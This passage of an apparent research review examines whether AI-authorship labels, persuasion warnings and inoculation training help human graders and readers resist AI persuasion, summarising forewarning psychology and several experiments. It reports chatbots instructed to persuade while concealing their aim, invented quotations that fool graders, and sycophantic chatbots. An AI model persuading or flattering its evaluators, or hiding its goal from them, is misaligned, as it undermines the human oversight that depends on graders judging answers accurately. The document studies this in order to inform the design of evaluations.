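People rated sound comments at about 3.8 whatever the label. Those who saw no author or an AI author therefore rated sound comments well over a point higher than faulty ones, while for those who saw a human author the gap was only about half a point. If the human labels had just made people more lenient, the ratings of sound comments would have risen too, so the labels seem to have made people worse at telling sound comments from faulty ones. People in the two groups with a mainly human author also spent about three minutes less on the task, which suggests that they checked less. Humans with AI assistance had actually written every comment, so one of the two most misleading labels was accurate.

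Labeling the comments as AI-written had no benefit over naming no author. The labels had little effect on three AI models that rated the same comments (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5). They did affect the models that judged literary style, so an AI judge's susceptibility to labels seems to depend on the task.

If platforms label most AI texts, readers may assume that unlabeled texts are human-written and trust them more. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it, because each of their participants read only one article. The findings of Nahar and colleagues make it plausible, since believing that a human wrote a text made people accept bad reasoning. The Chinese participants did see labeled and unlabeled posts side by side, but the study had no comparison group that read the same posts without any labels. It therefore cannot show how much of the 0.21-point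 gap between labeled and unlabeled accurate posts came from distrust of the labeled posts and how much from extra trust in the unlabeled ones.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act nevertheless requires those who deploy AI-generated content to label it, while two similar American bills introduced in 2023 did not pass, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025). Under the Act's Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, companies that provide chatbots must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must also disclose it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception is wide enough that the messages Gallegos and colleagues corrected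 by hand might have qualified if a publisher had taken that responsibility.

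## What did research before AI find about warning people of persuasion?

Forewarning means telling people that someone wants to change their minds, which an AI-authorship label doesn't do. Psychologists have tested such warnings since at least 1961, when Allyn and Festinger proposed that people who expect an opposing argument meet it with "hesitancy, suspicion, and perhaps some hostility." On average, warnings make messages less persuasive. But researchers mostly measured opinions rather than accuracy, and mostly studied people who already disagreed with the message.

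Warnings come in two main kinds. A topic-and-position warning tells people what a message will argue, and an intent warning tells them that it aims to persuade them. Quinn and Wood, in a chapter of *Resistance and Persuasion* (edited by Knowles and Linn, 2004), describe an experiment that used both. The intent warning told some participants that they would hear a recording "designed to change your mind," and the topic-and-position warning told others that the recording would argue for raising the New York subway fare to 50 cents. The card that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed chatbot users combined the two kinds. A grader who reads only that "this AI may try to persuade you" gets an intent warning.

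### How a warning might work

One explanation is that people prepare counterarguments. If they know what a message will argue, they can recall the reasons for their own view and think of objections before it arrives. Petty and Cacioppo tested this in 1977 by having people write down their thoughts after a warning. According to Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, those people ended up about three quarters of a standard deviation further from the message's position than people who had received neither warning nor message. If preparation explains the effect, people should resist more when there is a delay after the warning and less when they are distracted. The effect should also be stronger when the topic affects them personally, because they have more reason to prepare. An intent warning gives people nothing specific to prepare for, though it may still make them look for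 faults once the message begins.

Another explanation is reactance, which Jack Brehm described in 1966 as the urge to reassert a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. A person who learns that a message is meant to change their mind may feel that their freedom to hold an opinion is threatened. The feeling is unpleasant, and keeping their opinion relieves it. This takes little thought about the topic, so distraction should matter little. Intent warnings should work best because they make the pressure explicit, and people should resist more when the threatened freedom is important to them. Delay shouldn't help and may weaken the effect, since Bessarabova's *The Dynamics of Reactance and Cognitive Structure* found signs that reactance does not last.

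The third explanation comes from research on advertising. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe this knowledge as consumers' understanding of common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers want. A shopper who sees "only two left" may recognize a sales tactic, infer that the shop wants a quick decision, and give the claim less weight. A warning could help by bringing such knowledge to mind. The course notes *Persuasion and attitude change* cite Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that people's ability to infer a persuader's motive depends on how easily this knowledge comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. Distraction during the message should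 therefore weaken the defense. People recognize tactics as they read, so they need no delay before the message and no prior opinion on the topic.

| Explanation | Most useful warning | Delay after the warning | Distraction | Personal stake in the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing counterarguments | Topic and position | Helps | Weakens the effect | Strengthens the effect |
| Reactance | Intent | Doesn't help | Matters little | Strengthens the effect |
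| Persuasion knowledge | Intent, or a named tactic | Isn't needed | Weakens the effect if it continues during the message | Isn't needed, though attention is |

Some of these predictions are inferences from the theories, particularly in the last row, because the model was not designed to explain forewarning experiments.

### What the experiments found

Petty and Cacioppo ran another experiment in 1979, with 116 college students who received a message in favor of a new university policy. Some students believed that the policy would take effect soon, and others that it was years away. About half of each group first learned that the message was meant to persuade them. Among the 41 students who expected the policy soon, the warning reduced agreement with the message by 1.32 standard deviations. If opinions followed a bell curve, about 91% of the unwarned students in this group agreed more than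 the average warned student did. Among the 75 students who thought the policy was years away, the reduction was 0.17 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Reviewers long struggled to find a pattern in the results of studies on warnings, and in 1969 the psychologist William McGuire called the effects of warning people of persuasive intent "frustratingly elusive." Benoit's 1998 meta-analysis of 12 studies found that warned people were less persuaded than unwarned people. The average correlation between warning and resistance was 0.18, equivalent to a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was similar under all the conditions Benoit compared, but 12 studies are too few to detect most differences between conditions.

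Wood and Quinn gathered a larger set of studies and found nearly the same average, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. The two analyses overlap, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen warned person would be less persuaded than a randomly chosen unwarned person about 61% of the time. In the table, a negative number means warned people agreed less with the message.

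| Opinions after the message | Studies | Difference in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 17 | −0.38 (−0.48 to −0.28) |
| Intent only | 5 | −0.45 (−0.64 to −0.26) |
| Topic and position only | 7 | −0.42 (−0.58 to −0.26) |
| Intent, topic and position | 3 | −0.39 (−0.61 to −0.17) |
| High personal stake | 6 | −0.92 (−1.22 to −0.63) |
| Low personal stake | 6 | −0.01 (−0.25 to 0.23) |
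| Distraction between warning and message | 3 | +0.20 (−0.11 to 0.50) |
| People wrote down their thoughts after the warning | 3 | −0.64 (−0.94 to −0.33) |

Warnings did not completely eliminate the messages' effect. In seven studies, people who received both a warning and a message were still 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than people who received neither.

The results favor explanations involving thinking. Intent warnings worked no better than topic-and-position warnings, although reactance predicts they should work better. Wood and Quinn don't rule out reactance, because few of the original experiments checked whether people felt their freedom was threatened. Distraction removed the warnings' effect, which suggests that people need to think between the warning and the message. But all three distraction studies used topic-and-position warnings, so they don't show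 whether intent warnings would also fail when people are distracted.

Delay made no difference overall, but in three experiments on topics that affected the participants, a delay of 2 to 10 minutes increased resistance by 0.34 standard deviations. People seem to use the extra time only when they have a reason to.

Personal stake had the largest influence, but its exact size is uncertain. The average of −0.92 includes two experiments by Chen and colleagues (1992) that found effects of −2.31 and −2.70 in groups of only 10 and 20 people. In another of the six studies, the warning worked better on the topic with the lower stake.

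### Agreeing before the message arrives

A warning can also have the opposite effect. In 20 studies, researchers measured people's opinions after the warning but before the message. Warned people had already moved an average of 0.37 standard deviations toward the position they expected to hear.

Wood and Quinn's explanation, which builds on McGuire and Millman (1965), is that people dislike feeling gullible, so someone who expects to lose an argument can avoid the embarrassment by agreeing in advance. The results fit this account. The shift toward the message was 0.71 standard deviations when people expected to hear from an expert, but about zero when they expected to hear from a peer. It was larger, at 0.88, when they learned that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive. The shift nearly disappeared when the researchers announced they had canceled the message. Distraction did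 not reduce it, so it seems to require little thought. On topics with a high personal stake, people moved away from the expected message instead.

A rival explanation is that people move toward the middle of the scale to appear reasonable to others. This may happen when they expect a face-to-face discussion, since two experiments found larger shifts in that situation. But it doesn't explain why people also shifted when they expected to give their opinions privately, or why a warning that named only the topic had little effect.

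McGuire and Millman's warned participants moved slightly toward the message's position before reading it, but after reading it they held the same opinions as unwarned participants, so the early shift doesn't seem to last.

This is a reason to word warnings to graders carefully. A notice that an AI is "more persuasive than human experts" would describe it in the terms that produced the largest early shifts. The danger is probably small if graders decide only after reading the whole answer. It may be greater if the screen shows the AI's conclusion first and they start deciding before they see its argument.

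### What warnings cost when the message is true

If warnings helped people recognize bad arguments, they should reduce the influence of weak arguments more than that of strong ones. Wood and Quinn compared studies by the strength of their messages' arguments and found no significant difference in the warnings' effect. This is a rough test because it included only 17 studies, but there was no evidence that warnings made people better at recognizing bad arguments.

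Experiments on news provide more direct evidence, because they can include true items. In 2020, Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading information on social media modestly lowered belief in false headlines, but also lowered belief in true ones. Tags reading "Disputed" or "Rated false" on particular headlines lowered belief in those headlines without affecting belief in untagged true ones. Unlike a grader's warning, the tags had the advantage that someone had already checked the claims.

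Psychologists call it the "tainted truth" effect when a warning makes people discard accurate information. Freeze and colleagues studied it in 2021 by warning people about misinformation in news they had already read. Valid warnings helped people discard false details, but only slightly. When the news was accurate and the warning was wrong, people found the news less credible and discarded true information. These were not forewarnings, but a notice above every AI answer creates a similar problem because it casts doubt on correct answers as well as wrong ones.

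A warning can also backfire by repeating the claims it is meant to weaken. American television news programs have run "adwatches," which critique political advertisements and sometimes put words such as "misleading" over the picture. Quinn and Wood report that adwatches made viewers more skeptical in some studies, but in others made them remember the advertisement's arguments better and like the candidate more. They suggest that adwatches backfire when they repeat the arguments with little refutation, or conclude that most of them are true.

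### What carries over to human evaluators

The main difficulty in applying these results to graders is that Wood and Quinn included only warnings about messages that contradicted people's views. A grader checking a chemistry answer may have no view to defend. In *Biased Elaboration*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) distinguish between what enables one-sided thinking, such as existing beliefs about the topic, and what motivates it, such as a warning. A warned grader without an opinion would be motivated to think one-sidedly but would have few existing beliefs to draw on.

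Graders who work out their own answer first would have a position to defend, but that position might be wrong. People working alone on the quiz by Liu and colleagues were wrong about three times in ten. On similar questions, a warning that made graders keep their first answer would also stop them from correcting such mistakes.

The participants who thought hardest about the message and resisted it most usually had a personal reason to want it to be wrong, such as a policy that would soon affect them. Graders are like them in reading closely, which is part of the job, but a grader paid for accuracy has no such reason. Quinn and Wood expect that warnings can also make people care more about being accurate, but they note that experiments have barely examined this. In related research, people who learned that something might be biasing them adjusted their judgments to compensate. A grader who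 did this after reading a sound argument for a correct answer would make their verdict less accurate.

Graders may also lack the knowledge to argue back. Valli and Nai (2022) report that counterarguing works best when people are motivated and able to process the message. Even a strong warning can't help a grader object to a step in a proof they can't follow, and a time limit of a few minutes makes objecting harder.

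Such a grader can become more suspicious or more attentive, reactions that Knowles and Linn call distrust and scrutiny. Distrust is wariness about the persuader's motives. It requires no expertise, but it would mostly raise the grader's criterion. Scrutiny means examining each point and accepting only the strong ones. It could improve discrimination, but only if the grader can tell strong points from weak ones.

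Persuasion knowledge may be more useful to graders who don't know the subject. They need no expertise to look up a suspicious quotation in the article it supposedly comes from. But correct answers also use statistics, expert endorsement and a confident tone, so recognizing a tactic helps graders tell right answers from wrong ones only if the tactic is more common in wrong answers. Even then, a general warning doesn't teach graders which tactics to look for, whereas inoculation tries to.

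Wood and Quinn recommend warnings that urge people to think carefully and focus them on the issue instead of the risk of looking gullible. For a grader, "check each figure against the article before deciding" follows this advice better than "don't let the AI fool you." Timing may also matter, because people in the studies Wood and Quinn analyzed expected the message within 15 minutes of the warning, while a grader warned at the start of a shift may still be judging answers hours later.

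## Does warning people that an AI is trying to persuade them work?

In two sets of experiments from 2026, telling people that an AI might try to change their minds cut its effect on their political opinions roughly in half. In a third 2026 study, a similar notice had no detectable effect when an AI argued against people's conspiracy theories. Those theories were mostly false, so people were better off not resisting. None of these experiments directly tested whether a warning makes people resist wrong arguments without making them resist right ones.

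### Disclosing a chatbot's aim and instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recruited 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026. Each person rated their support for one policy, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot, and rated the policy again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and was instructed to argue for the policy with facts, studies and expert opinion, without disclosing its goal. Everyone knew the conversation was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy."

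Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose the 60 policies from 688 that Hackenburg and colleagues had used. They favored those on which chatbots had moved opinion most, so that there would be an influence for the notice to reduce.

One group saw an ordinary chat window. Another first saw a card with the European Union's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was a chatbot. A third saw the same card with the chatbot's aim, position and instructions added. People had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and a short version of the notice remained above and below the chat. The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in, so it could not adapt to it.

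| Notice | Rise in support (0–100 scale) | People who correctly recalled the notice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points | – |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 97.8% |
| AI label plus aim and instructions | 6.3 points | 79.1% |

The label made no difference. The raw figures are half a point apart, but the label group started with slightly lower support, and adjusting for this reduced the gap to 0.06 points. A small gap can also come from a study too weak to detect an effect, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically zero. The 90% confidence interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08, entirely within those limits, so the test ruled out both a reduction and an increase of 3.7 points. The label is therefore unlikely to have removed more than about a sixth of the chatbot's influence.

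People probably learned nothing from the label. In every group, 98–99% said afterwards that they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

The fuller disclosure, which did give them new information, reduced the shift by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). That is a quarter of a standard deviation, somewhat less than the average of 0.38 that Wood and Quinn found for warnings in older experiments. The estimated effect was protective on all 60 policies, but the statistical model pulls the estimates for single policies toward the average, which makes a uniform result more likely. About a fifth of the group did not remember the disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced the shift by 8.57 points among those who took it in.

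People who saw the disclosure also argued back more. On seven-point scales, they scored 0.49 points higher than the label group on counterarguing and 0.71 points higher on awareness that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict. In the transcripts, 15.5% of them openly disagreed at least once, compared with 7.1% of people who saw no notice. Anger did not rise significantly, which fits counterarguing better than reactance. But people answered the questions about counterarguing after giving their final opinion rating, so we can't conclude from their answers that counterarguing caused the resistance.

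Rauchfleisch and Jungherr list several limits. The card revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and people may have reacted mainly to the concealment. The study used one model, one style of persuasion and policies chosen because opinion on them moves easily, though the disclosure worked about as well on the less persuadable half of the policies. Participants had to stay for two rounds of chat, whereas people outside a study could leave after reading the card. Disclosure also depends on the honesty of the company that writes it. The most important limit for graders is that the effect may fade with repetition. Participants saw the card once, while a grader might see it above hundreds of answers.

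An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, so the disclosure halved the influence of largely accurate information. That information may still have been misleading, because a chatbot told to promote a policy can present only the facts that favor it. The disclosure also made people think worse of the campaign and support stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments using chatbots to inform the public could face the same reaction.

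### A warning about AI in general

Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that doesn't depend on knowing a particular AI's goal, so developers could also show it to graders. They warned that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they make honest mistakes, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. They also warned that the models may present information selectively and emphasize one side of an issue.

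In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of fifteen political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with xAI's Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's starting view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. Some people in the second experiment read a specific warning, which also included the position the AI would argue for.

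| Experiment | Warning | Effect on opinion change, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | General | −1.81 (−2.89 to −0.74) |
| Fifteen questions | General | −3.23 (−6.51 to 0.04) |
| Fifteen questions | General plus the AI's position | −3.50 (−6.93 to −0.06) |

Naming the position in the warning made no significant difference (p = 0.86). This is encouraging for graders, who could only get a general warning. But the intervals in the second experiment are wide enough that the specific warning could still be a few points more effective.

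The warnings did not significantly change general trust in AI. The estimated effect was a fall of 0.83 points on a 0–100 scale (interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69).

### Half of the effect, or two points?

Orchinik and Rand pooled the two experiments and found that warnings reduced opinion change by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). When they pooled the results in points, the reduction was 2.06 points (0.73 to 3.40), which is only 24% of the control groups' average opinion change of 8.42 points.

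The mismatch comes from the order of the calculations. The two experiments gave 32 comparisons, one for each style of argument in the housing experiment and one for each combination of question and warning in the other. Orchinik and Rand calculated the percentage by dividing the effect in each comparison by the opinion change in its own control group, then averaging the 32 results. They calculated the figure in points by averaging the effects without dividing. Dividing that figure by the average opinion change in the control groups gives a different percentage, because the two methods weight the comparisons differently.

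Suppose opinions move by 4 points on one topic and 16 on another, and a warning halves both shifts. It removes 2 points from the first and 8 from the second, so the average percentage reduction is 50% however the topics are weighted. If the study measured the first topic far more precisely, so that it gets 90% of the weight in the average point reduction, that average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 points. If the average shift weights the topics equally, it is 10 points. Dividing 2.6 by 10 gives a reduction of 26%, which understates the 50% reduction on each topic.

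Something similar probably happened here. Each housing comparison used about a thousand people and an average of five questions, whereas each political question had about 80 people across all three groups. The average in points would therefore mostly reflect the housing results, and at 2.06 it is close to their 1.81. If the warning also halved opinion change on housing, opinions on housing moved by less than four points without it.

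The percentage is the better guide to how much of an AI's influence a warning removes, provided that warnings remove a similar share everywhere. The 32 comparisons showed no significant variation, but each question had so few people that real variation could easily have gone undetected. The percentage may even be too low. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, and because the chatbots usually argued against people's starting views, this drift would look like persuasion that the warning had failed to prevent. But half of a small shift is still small, and two points on a 100-point scale would rarely turn an opponent of a policy into a supporter.

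### Warning people who believe conspiracy theories

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found a much weaker effect. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The average was 81.8. GPT-4 then argued against the theory for three rounds, and people rated their confidence again. To find out why such conversations work, the researchers changed one feature at a time and compared each version with the standard one.

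| Version | People | Fall in belief, in points | Difference from standard version, adjusted for starting belief (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 333 | 10.9 | – |
| People learned that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| People learned that they would debate the AI | 131 | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
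| AI told to keep its answers short | 137 | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

Telling people about the AI's goal did not detectably reduce the AI's effect on their beliefs. The debate version was also a kind of forewarning, because it told people that they and the AI would each try to persuade the other. In these two versions combined, belief fell by about 10.5 points, almost as much as in the standard version.

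Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly reduced the effect. Without them, the AI turned to stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Costello and colleagues also found that belief fell more when the AI's opening message relied more on evidence and cited more sources, but not when it did more to build rapport. The ban removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered most.

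In a second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to each person's reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a conversation. This makes the findings more relevant to graders, who often read a single answer.

The estimate for the warning is imprecise. With 132 people warned, the warning had to remove about 5.8 points, or 53% of the standard effect, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The best estimate is that 84% of the effect remained. Costello and colleagues estimate a 97% probability that at least half of it remained, but only a 68% probability that at least three quarters did. Of the versions that did not differ credibly from the standard one, only the warning version has an interval that includes a loss of more than half the effect.

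### Why might the results differ?

These results may differ less than they seem to. Orchinik and Rand's pooled estimate is a reduction of two points, almost exactly what Costello and colleagues observed. Even a halving, about 5.4 points, falls just inside Costello and colleagues' interval. A modest effect on conspiracy beliefs is therefore quite possible, but one as large as the 6.8 points in the British experiment is unlikely. Across three experiments on conspiracy beliefs, conversations also reduced belief less among people who trusted AI less, by 10.7 points at one standard deviation below average trust, compared with 17.4 points at one standard deviation above. Wariness seems to weaken the effect of good evidence without eliminating it. If warnings work in the same way, they would also make graders slightly less likely to accept correct answers.

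The warnings were also worded differently. Costello and colleagues added one sentence to a paragraph of instructions that still described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental," so a reader could conclude there was nothing to worry about. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the actual instructions, and Orchinik and Rand explained how an AI can mislead by selecting its facts. If wording explains the gap, developers could make people more resistant by writing blunter warnings, but that wouldn't necessarily improve their judgment. The age of the model is a less likely explanation because, although GPT-4 is older than the models in the other studies, the warning also worked against GPT-4.1, which isn't much newer.

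Orchinik and Rand raise another possibility, that warnings protect opinions better than factual beliefs. Someone can accept every fact about a housing policy and still oppose it, because the opinion also depends on what they value. It is harder to accept the evidence that the moon landing was real and still believe it was faked. If this is right, warnings would have little effect on people who grade factual answers. A warned grader would still accept sound evidence, but might be fooled by invented statistics as easily as an unwarned one.

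A newer experiment counts against a simple division of this kind. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue truthfully for the consensus among economists. One group first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing political party and saw a picture of its maker's chief executive with a politician from that party. This warning reduced the chatbot's corrective effect by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). A milder version without the picture reduced it by 23%. Both warnings had significantly more effect than a notice that named no party and told people that AI models have biases that developers try to correct.

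Warnings can therefore make evidence about facts less persuasive, at least when they give people a partisan reason to distrust the source. These warnings alleged bias instead of disclosing an intention to persuade, and people may react more strongly to a political opponent than to a persuader. As in the British experiment, warned people argued more. Those given the stronger warning also wrote more, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

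Warnings would help graders most if they made people discount one-sided arguments but not strong evidence. A warned grader would then resist a persuasive case for a wrong answer and still accept a well-supported right one. The three main studies are compatible with this. Political questions usually have reasonable arguments on both sides, so a warned person has good reason to suspect that half of them are missing. The evidence against most popular conspiracy theories, however, doesn't depend on leaving out the other side's arguments.

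But nobody has shown that this is the reason. Costello and colleagues did not warn anyone about the AI that argued without facts, so they can't tell whether a warning would have weakened it more than the AI that used facts. Orchinik and Rand tested warnings against both factual and emotional arguments, and found no sign that the warning had less effect on the factual ones. The economic experiment fits the idea even less well, because its chatbot argued for an expert consensus. Strong evidence also helps only if the reader can recognize it. In the study by Wen and colleagues, invented quotations looked like strong evidence to a grader who had three minutes to check them.

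### When there is little to argue against

Warnings have worked poorly where people had no opinion to defend. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, people chose an e-book with help from a chatbot that promoted a random fifth of the catalog. One group was told beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw the word "Sponsored" beside each of them. They chose a promoted book 55.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels, which was not a significant difference. When asked afterwards which books the chatbot had favored, they averaged only 35.1% for accuracy, even though each of those books had carried a label. They may have read the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice.

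*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about social questions while an AI suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. People's own views moved toward the slant, and warning them about it before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. Part of the influence came from people writing the biased views into their own text, so they were not facing someone else's argument that they could rebut.

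Ibrahim and colleagues found the same problem with flattery. They tested labels on a chatbot that people consulted about conflicts with others. The strongest label warned that the chatbot was sycophantic and that this could harm relationships and well-being. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot and made them depend on it less, but left them just as susceptible to its influence. People who are told they were right have little reason to look for counterarguments.

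Many grading tasks are more like these cases than like a political debate, because the grader has no position to protect. The reductions of about half may therefore be close to the most a warning can do for graders, rather than the effect to expect.

### Were warned people more accurate?

None of the three main studies shows that warnings made people's beliefs more accurate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, and Orchinik and Rand, measured opinions that can't be right or wrong. Costello and colleagues studied belief in conspiracy theories, which can be false, but their AI argued against the theories, so a more effective warning would have left people more mistaken. Warned people's belief in the theories fell slightly less than unwarned people's, but the difference could be due to chance.

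DiGiuseppe and Robison found a clearer drawback. Among people who began with a strong misconception, 34.4% abandoned it completely after a conversation without a warning, compared with 22.1% of those who got the stronger warning. If the economists' consensus is right, the stronger warning kept about one in eight of these people from abandoning a mistaken belief.

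## Can people be trained in advance to resist persuasion?

A warning tells people to be on guard, but rarely what to look for. Inoculation adds an example of the manipulation and a rebuttal. This helps people recognize manipulation techniques, but researchers disagree about whether it also helps them tell true claims from false ones, and the benefit usually shrinks within weeks.

### McGuire's experiments

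In the early 1960s, William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis studied beliefs that almost everyone held and hardly anyone had heard challenged, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. McGuire expected these beliefs to be easy to change, just as someone raised in a germ-free room would have little immunity to disease. People who have never had to defend toothbrushing have no replies ready when an essay argues that it is harmful.

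McGuire's inoculation had three parts: a threat, a weakened attack and a refutation. The threat showed people that their belief was open to attack, which gave them a reason to prepare. The weakened attack was a few objections stated too briefly to persuade anyone, and the refutation explained what was wrong with each. Later, people read a full-strength attack and rated the belief on a 15-point scale. As Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, the attack affected inoculated people less than people who had read only supporting arguments or nothing at all.

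McGuire and Papageorgis also attacked beliefs with arguments that had not come up in the inoculation, and inoculated people still resisted. This wider protection, if it holds, matters for AI because no trainer can foresee every argument a model will produce.

In a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, inoculated people resisted attacks better than untreated people by 0.43 standard deviations, and better than people who had read supporting arguments by 0.22. Inoculation protected people about as well against new arguments as against rehearsed ones. The 0.43 is only slightly more than the 0.38 that Wood and Quinn found for warnings alone. The two analyses pooled different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to expect training to work much better than a warning.

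McGuire's method protected beliefs that people already held. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, points out that people who use AI instead need the ability to judge which outputs to trust. Graders need the same ability.

### From single claims to manipulation techniques

Some modern inoculations still target one false claim. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) prepared people for a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about human-caused climate change. This kind of inoculation requires the trainer to know the false claim in advance. A trainer of graders usually can't, so teaching graders to recognize techniques that appear in many false claims is more relevant.

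*Bad News*, the game whose results Higham and colleagues reanalyzed, takes this approach. Players run a simulated social media account and spread their own misinformation, using six techniques that include polarization and conspiratorial reasoning. The examples are humorous so that players can see the flaws. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about techniques such as emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating. They showed videos to about 5 million people as YouTube advertisements. In a quiz within 24 hours, viewers recognized the technique about 5 to 10% more often than people who hadn't seen the video.

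Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, later illustrated one of these lessons with a 19-second Instagram advertisement about an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer." The advertisement warns viewers that posts may manipulate their emotions, which is the threat. The headline is the weakened attack, because few people are afraid of yoga. A viewer can refute it by deleting the emotional words. The remaining text, "Yoga linked to cancer," includes no study or figures, so the alarm came from the wording and not from evidence. Viewers can repeat this exercise with headlines about vaccines or crime.

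The exercise shows how the headline persuades readers, but not whether yoga causes cancer. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that emotionally charged content isn't necessarily fallacious. The AI answer "never mix bleach and ammonia, because the gas can kill you" is frightening and correct, but a grader who learned only to distrust frightening language might mark it down.

### Better judgment, or just more suspicion?

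*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed five published studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19 misinformation. The original researchers had concluded that the games helped people spot misinformation. But they compared average ratings, and some paid little attention to true news. One team showed people 18 false headlines and 3 true ones, then left the true ones out of its main analysis.

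Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well people told true news from fake, and a separate index to measure their general tendency to call news false. They compared how both measures changed in people who played an inoculation game and in people who played Tetris or did nothing.

| Change from before to after, in standard deviations | Inoculation game | Tetris or nothing | Difference |
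|---|---|---|---|
| Telling true news from fake | +0.17 | +0.09 | 0.08 (p = 0.61) |
| Tendency to call news false | +0.57 | +0.16 | 0.41 (p = 0.01) |

The games clearly made people more suspicious. Players improved slightly at telling true from fake, but not significantly more than people in the control groups.

The reanalysis also shows that the choice of test items can make people's judgment appear to improve. In the first *Bad News* study, the true headlines were obviously true and the fake ones were ambiguous. A game that only made people more skeptical of all headlines would lower ratings of the ambiguous ones most, which would look like better judgment. In a study of *Go Viral!*, players were better at telling true headlines from fake ones a week later, but so were people who had played Tetris. The follow-up test used different headlines, which seem to have been easier.

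Four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria then tested *Bad News* on 353 fellow students, using 24 false tweets and 8 true ones (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023, *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*). After playing, students believed the false tweets less, by 0.58 standard deviations, but they also believed the true tweets less, by 0.51. In one team's data, belief in false tweets fell significantly more than belief in true ones, but the combined data showed no improvement in telling them apart. A Bayesian test favored no improvement over some improvement by about eight to one.

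Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants. They found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news and did not make them more suspicious overall.

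This is the strongest evidence that inoculation improves judgment, but Stafford notes that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, adding more of them wouldn't remove it. For example, if the fake news always had unrealistically clear signs of manipulation, people could learn to spot those signs without becoming much better at judging real news. Stafford also cites the experiment by Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence that inoculation only raises suspicion. But that experiment didn't test inoculation, so the Victoria replications are a more direct check.

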